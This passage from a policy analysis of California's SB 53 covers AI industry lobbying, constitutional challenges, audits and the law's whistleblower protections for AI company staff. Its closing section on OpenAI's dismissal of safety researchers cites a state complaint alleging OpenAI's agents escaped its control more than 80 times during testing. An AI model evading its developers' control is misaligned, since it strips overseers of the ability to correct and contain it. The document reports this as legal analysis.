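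Mebust told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. He said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with TechNet. His account shows that both organizations had access, but it does not connect either to a particular edit. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who had proposed individual changes. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a later San Francisco Public Press investigation, reports that the outlet requested legislative records and received only letters to other committees. The Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office under a legal exemption. Without those records, crediting most of the edits to a particular company is guesswork.

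### Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz

Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, but it also launched a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to resist AI regulation. The two are consistent if Meta saw SB 53 as about as much regulation as it would accept. The Public Press reported that Google had taken no public position when Newsom signed the bill. Microsoft and xAI did not register a position with the Assembly committee, though a company can also lobby privately or through a trade group.

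Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, was a more active opponent of state regulation. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into the super PAC Leading the Future.

This campaign extended to New York, where the Legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future and OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with SB 53, and that Hochul proposed replacing its whole text with language taken almost word for word from California's law. The sponsors resisted and kept stronger accountability provisions. Companies could now use SB 53 to weaken other states' bills, though preferring it to the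 RAISE Act does not mean they liked it.

### Interstate commerce and federal override

Andreessen Horowitz also argued in 2025 that many state AI laws might be unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it. An AI company usually offers the same model throughout the country, so a California rule on how the company manages its risks affects customers and developers in every other state. Fifty such rules could make a national product very expensive to offer.

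The main reply is that a state law can be constitutional even if it has large effects elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork Californians ate. The Court rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. Its main concern in such cases is whether a state favors its own businesses over outsiders. SB 53 applies the same rules to in-state and out-of-state companies, and the five companies the Public Press identified as covered in 2025 were all in the Bay Area.

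A court could still strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits. That would be hard to show for SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and follow policies that many of them already had. The argument would be stronger against a state law that forced a company to change its models, especially if another state required the opposite.

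Congress could override SB 53 much more easily than a court could, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, President Trump directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. The order could not by itself repeal SB 53, which took effect three weeks later. In August 2026 Congress was still arguing over a national standard.

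### How far audits have returned

The July committee added audits despite objections from the technology industry, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. An independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its safety rules, and whether those rules were too vague to judge compliance. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary. The committee compared going without independent audits to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 as the start date because there were few qualified auditors and no settled standards for their work.

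The two auditing laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, address that shortage but do not restore the audit requirement. AB 1405's register of auditors will open a year before the abandoned audits would have begun. The independent testing that officials recommended under Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 would go further, but the Legislature has not enacted it.

Until it does, the state has few ways to find out whether a company is following its framework. Transformer wrote in September 2025 that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company speaking up.

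## The whistleblower protections

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53 and covers every industry, bars retaliation against employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Employees do not have to be right, but they need reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation.

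An AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. Suppose that, before SB 53, a developer found that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and decided to release it anyway. An employee who warned the state might have had nothing illegal to report. Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out this gap in their comments to the Working Group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, arguing that a special law for AI employees who report illegality would be redundant unless it also protected reports of danger. They suggested borrowing the standard of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act.

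Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. That September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a US Senate committee that people leaving the company would lose all their equity unless they signed a promise not to criticize it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. They also had to keep the agreement secret.

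### Who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. They bar frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee for making a protected report, and from using a policy or contract to prevent such a report. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

It is unclear how many people the whistleblower protections cover, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from early 2026, offers a broad and a narrow reading. The Labor Code has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorized access to model weights that causes only property damage. On the broad reading, anyone who works on information security arguably helps to manage that risk, so the protections could cover many people.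 On the narrow reading, they cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report either of two things:

- the developer is creating a catastrophic risk that puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger";
- the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

In both cases the employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, as under section 1102.5. Catastrophic risk has the same high thresholds as in the rest of the law, but the whistleblower protections also require a danger to health or safety. An evaluator who warned of a cyberattack that would destroy $2 billion of data but hurt nobody might therefore have no protection, even though the risk counts as catastrophic.

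A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior at the company, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and both the Institute for Law & AI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubted whether it includes members of Congress. The list omits OES, which receives incident reports from companies, but employees can still report violations of law to it under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.

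Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. State law already requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law. The Institute for Law & AI criticized SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality to people who report outside the company, which is a little too harsh given these protections. Confidentiality is less certain after the initial review, because the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

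The chapter applies to foundation models in general, not only to frontier models, so an evaluator at Anthropic could report a catastrophic danger from a Claude model below the computing threshold. But the employer must be a frontier developer, and outsiders cannot always tell which companies are. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Employees at other companies might need confidential information about their employer's training compute to work out whether the law protects them.

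### Notices, anonymous reports and lawsuits

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can post a notice in the workplace, give the same notice to new hires and periodically send it to remote staff. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice once a year and have them acknowledge it.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

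An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the new chapter if the company punished them. The Institute for Law & AI also noted that the law does not stop a company from trying to identify the source. Identifying them would not be difficult if only a few dozen people can use the channel and the report describes a test that three of them ran.

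OpenAI and Anthropic already had internal channels for raising concerns. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, a commitment SB 53 does not require. The law adds the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors, and a company can no longer drop its channel when it revises its policies.

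An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose an evaluator writes to the Attorney General about an unsafe model, and the company fires her three weeks later, citing poor performance. She must first show that her letter was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps her considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

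The evaluator can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to get her job back while the case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

Luskin complained that the chapter does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it permits arbitration agreements, which can keep a dispute out of court. The missing remedies may matter less than they seem to, since SB 53 adds its remedies to those in other state laws and the Institute for Law & AI expects a successful employee to be able to recover damages. For a company with $500 million in revenue, such a lawsuit is a much greater threat than the state's fine. The state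 can impose up to $10,000 per violation of the whistleblower rules, while a large developer that publishes a defective framework risks up to $1 million.

### How the protections shrank

In March 2025, SB 53 had no transparency rules, but its whistleblower protections were already detailed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a draft that protected any employee who reported a "critical risk" or a misleading statement about how the company managed one. The draft also included the anonymous channel, the burden of proof favorable to whistleblowers, and the court orders. The committee received no opposition in time for its April hearing.

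The July draft added protection for outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, and for those firms' employees. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop these firms or their employees from going to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the draft as covering employees and contractors.

Legislators made most of the cuts between 2 and 5 September. They removed contractors, narrowed "employee" to "covered employee", and required a "specific and substantial danger" in addition to a catastrophic risk. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It did not list the narrower class of employees, although that change probably excluded most of the workforce.

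The new wording about danger closely resembles the phrase that Bullock and Arnold had recommended, but it adds a condition for employees to meet, whereas their phrase would have widened protection. Under the federal law, a substantial and specific danger is enough by itself, but SB 53 also requires that the danger result from a catastrophic risk.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought protecting too many people would let some abuse the law, and wanted to balance public safety against trade secrets. Trade secrets are a good reason to limit who can receive a report, which the bill already did, but a weaker reason to deny protection to a salesperson or contractor who writes to the same Attorney General.

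### Objections from both sides

The trade groups had objected to separate whistleblower rules for one industry and to a subjective definition of risk. AI companies now have duties that other employers do not, but industry-specific rules are common. Federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith, and California protects health care workers who report unsafe care.

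The Working Group also considered insiders important for "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability". Most of what matters about an unreleased model happens inside the company, and the Senate Judiciary Committee said that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these systems without insiders' help. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Working Group favored protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

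The complaint about subjective terms is stronger. Nobody can calculate whether a model's flaw might kill 40 people or 60. But this uncertainty also puts employees at risk, because they could lose their jobs over a judgment that a court may later find unreasonable. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". She overstated the problem, because employees need reasonable cause, not proof. Still, the fear of misjudging whether the law protects them could keep employees quiet.

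SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, so they can speak up before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law generally protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but this appears to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report. When the outlet asked Wiener about this in November 2025, he also said that employees can report before harm occurs.

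The better criticism is that the definition excludes many serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The definition also mostly excludes harm by people who use AI, unless the AI helps with weapons of mass destruction. If a criminal directed a model to attack hospital computers, the attack probably would not count, however many patients died, because it would have human oversight. The exception for lawful federal activity creates another gap. Luskin compared it to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health.

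Luskin preferred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. The reported risk would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed the whistleblower protections among the bill's main provisions. None of its three reservations concerned the people legislators had just excluded from those protections. OpenAI's letter to Newsom does not mention whistleblowers, and Lehane did not explain whether deemed compliance should also relieve companies of their duties to employees.

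### Four people with the same warning

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a frontier model that, according to its own tests, could help amateurs make a biological weapon. In the first case, the developer's framework allows the release, and in the second, the developer releases the model even though its framework forbids it. The table shows which section of the Labor Code would protect each person from retaliation by the developer.

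| Who speaks, and to whom | The framework allows the release | The framework forbids the release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator, to the Attorney General | Section 1107.1 | Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 |
| Sales engineer, to the Attorney General | Probably neither | Section 1102.5 |
| Contracted tester, to the Attorney General | Neither | Neither |
| Risk evaluator, to a journalist | Neither | Neither |

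The second version helps the sales engineer a lot. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a broken promise is now a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports one. Making a misleading safety claim or failing to report an incident is also a violation, and employees who report either have the same protection. This may be the most important thing SB 53 did for whistleblowers, and it comes mainly from the transparency chapter. The requirement to comply also gives companies one more reason to keep their frameworks vague. Bullock and Arnold had warned of a similar problem in the Working Group's draft, which seemed to protect reports of danger only if the company had broken its own policies.

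A contracted tester could argue that long, full-time work for one company makes them an employee in practice. If an outside firm employs the tester, section 1102.5 might restrain that firm, but the developer could still end the contract. The July draft would have barred the developer from using a contract to stop the tester from reporting. Excluding contractors is hard to defend, because developers often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behavior.

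An evaluator who talks to a journalist has no protection under either section, even if the danger is imminent. If she also writes to the Attorney General, her letter is still protected. The company could argue that it fired her only for talking to the press. If she had shown that the letter contributed to the firing, the company would have to prove its claim by clear and convincing evidence.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

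OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further detail. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

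The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

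These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have authorized Korbak to work with METR and still have objected to something he shared. Without knowing what that was, outsiders cannot tell whether he shared more than his job allowed or whether the company used a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic.

Congressman Greg Casar thought the dismissals looked like retaliation against whistleblowers. But METR is a private organization, and it is not among the recipients of protected disclosures in section 1107.1 or 1102.5. Before Korbak gave his account, Charlie Bullock, who had advised the Working Group on this subject, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations. He added that there probably should not be one, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. A right to share company secrets with any group that studies AI safety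 would be very broad. Protection for disclosures to an evaluator the company has invited in would be much narrower, and would cover a relationship that outside testing depends on.

Neither Chan nor Nolan reported that any of the three had brought a claim under SB 53. The law could have protected a safety complaint to a superior at OpenAI, but Korbak's account of his dismissal concerns his contact with METR.

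An employee who took information about the Hugging Face attack to the state would have been in a stronger position. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims against OpenAI over the attack under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. If those laws apply, an employee could use section 1102.5 to report the conduct as a violation of them, even though the attack does not fit easily into SB 53's definitions. Officials might want such reports because, the complaint alleges, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

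From January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous totals of only those reports that covered employees made under the new chapter, so they will exclude, for example, a sales engineer's report under section 1102.5.
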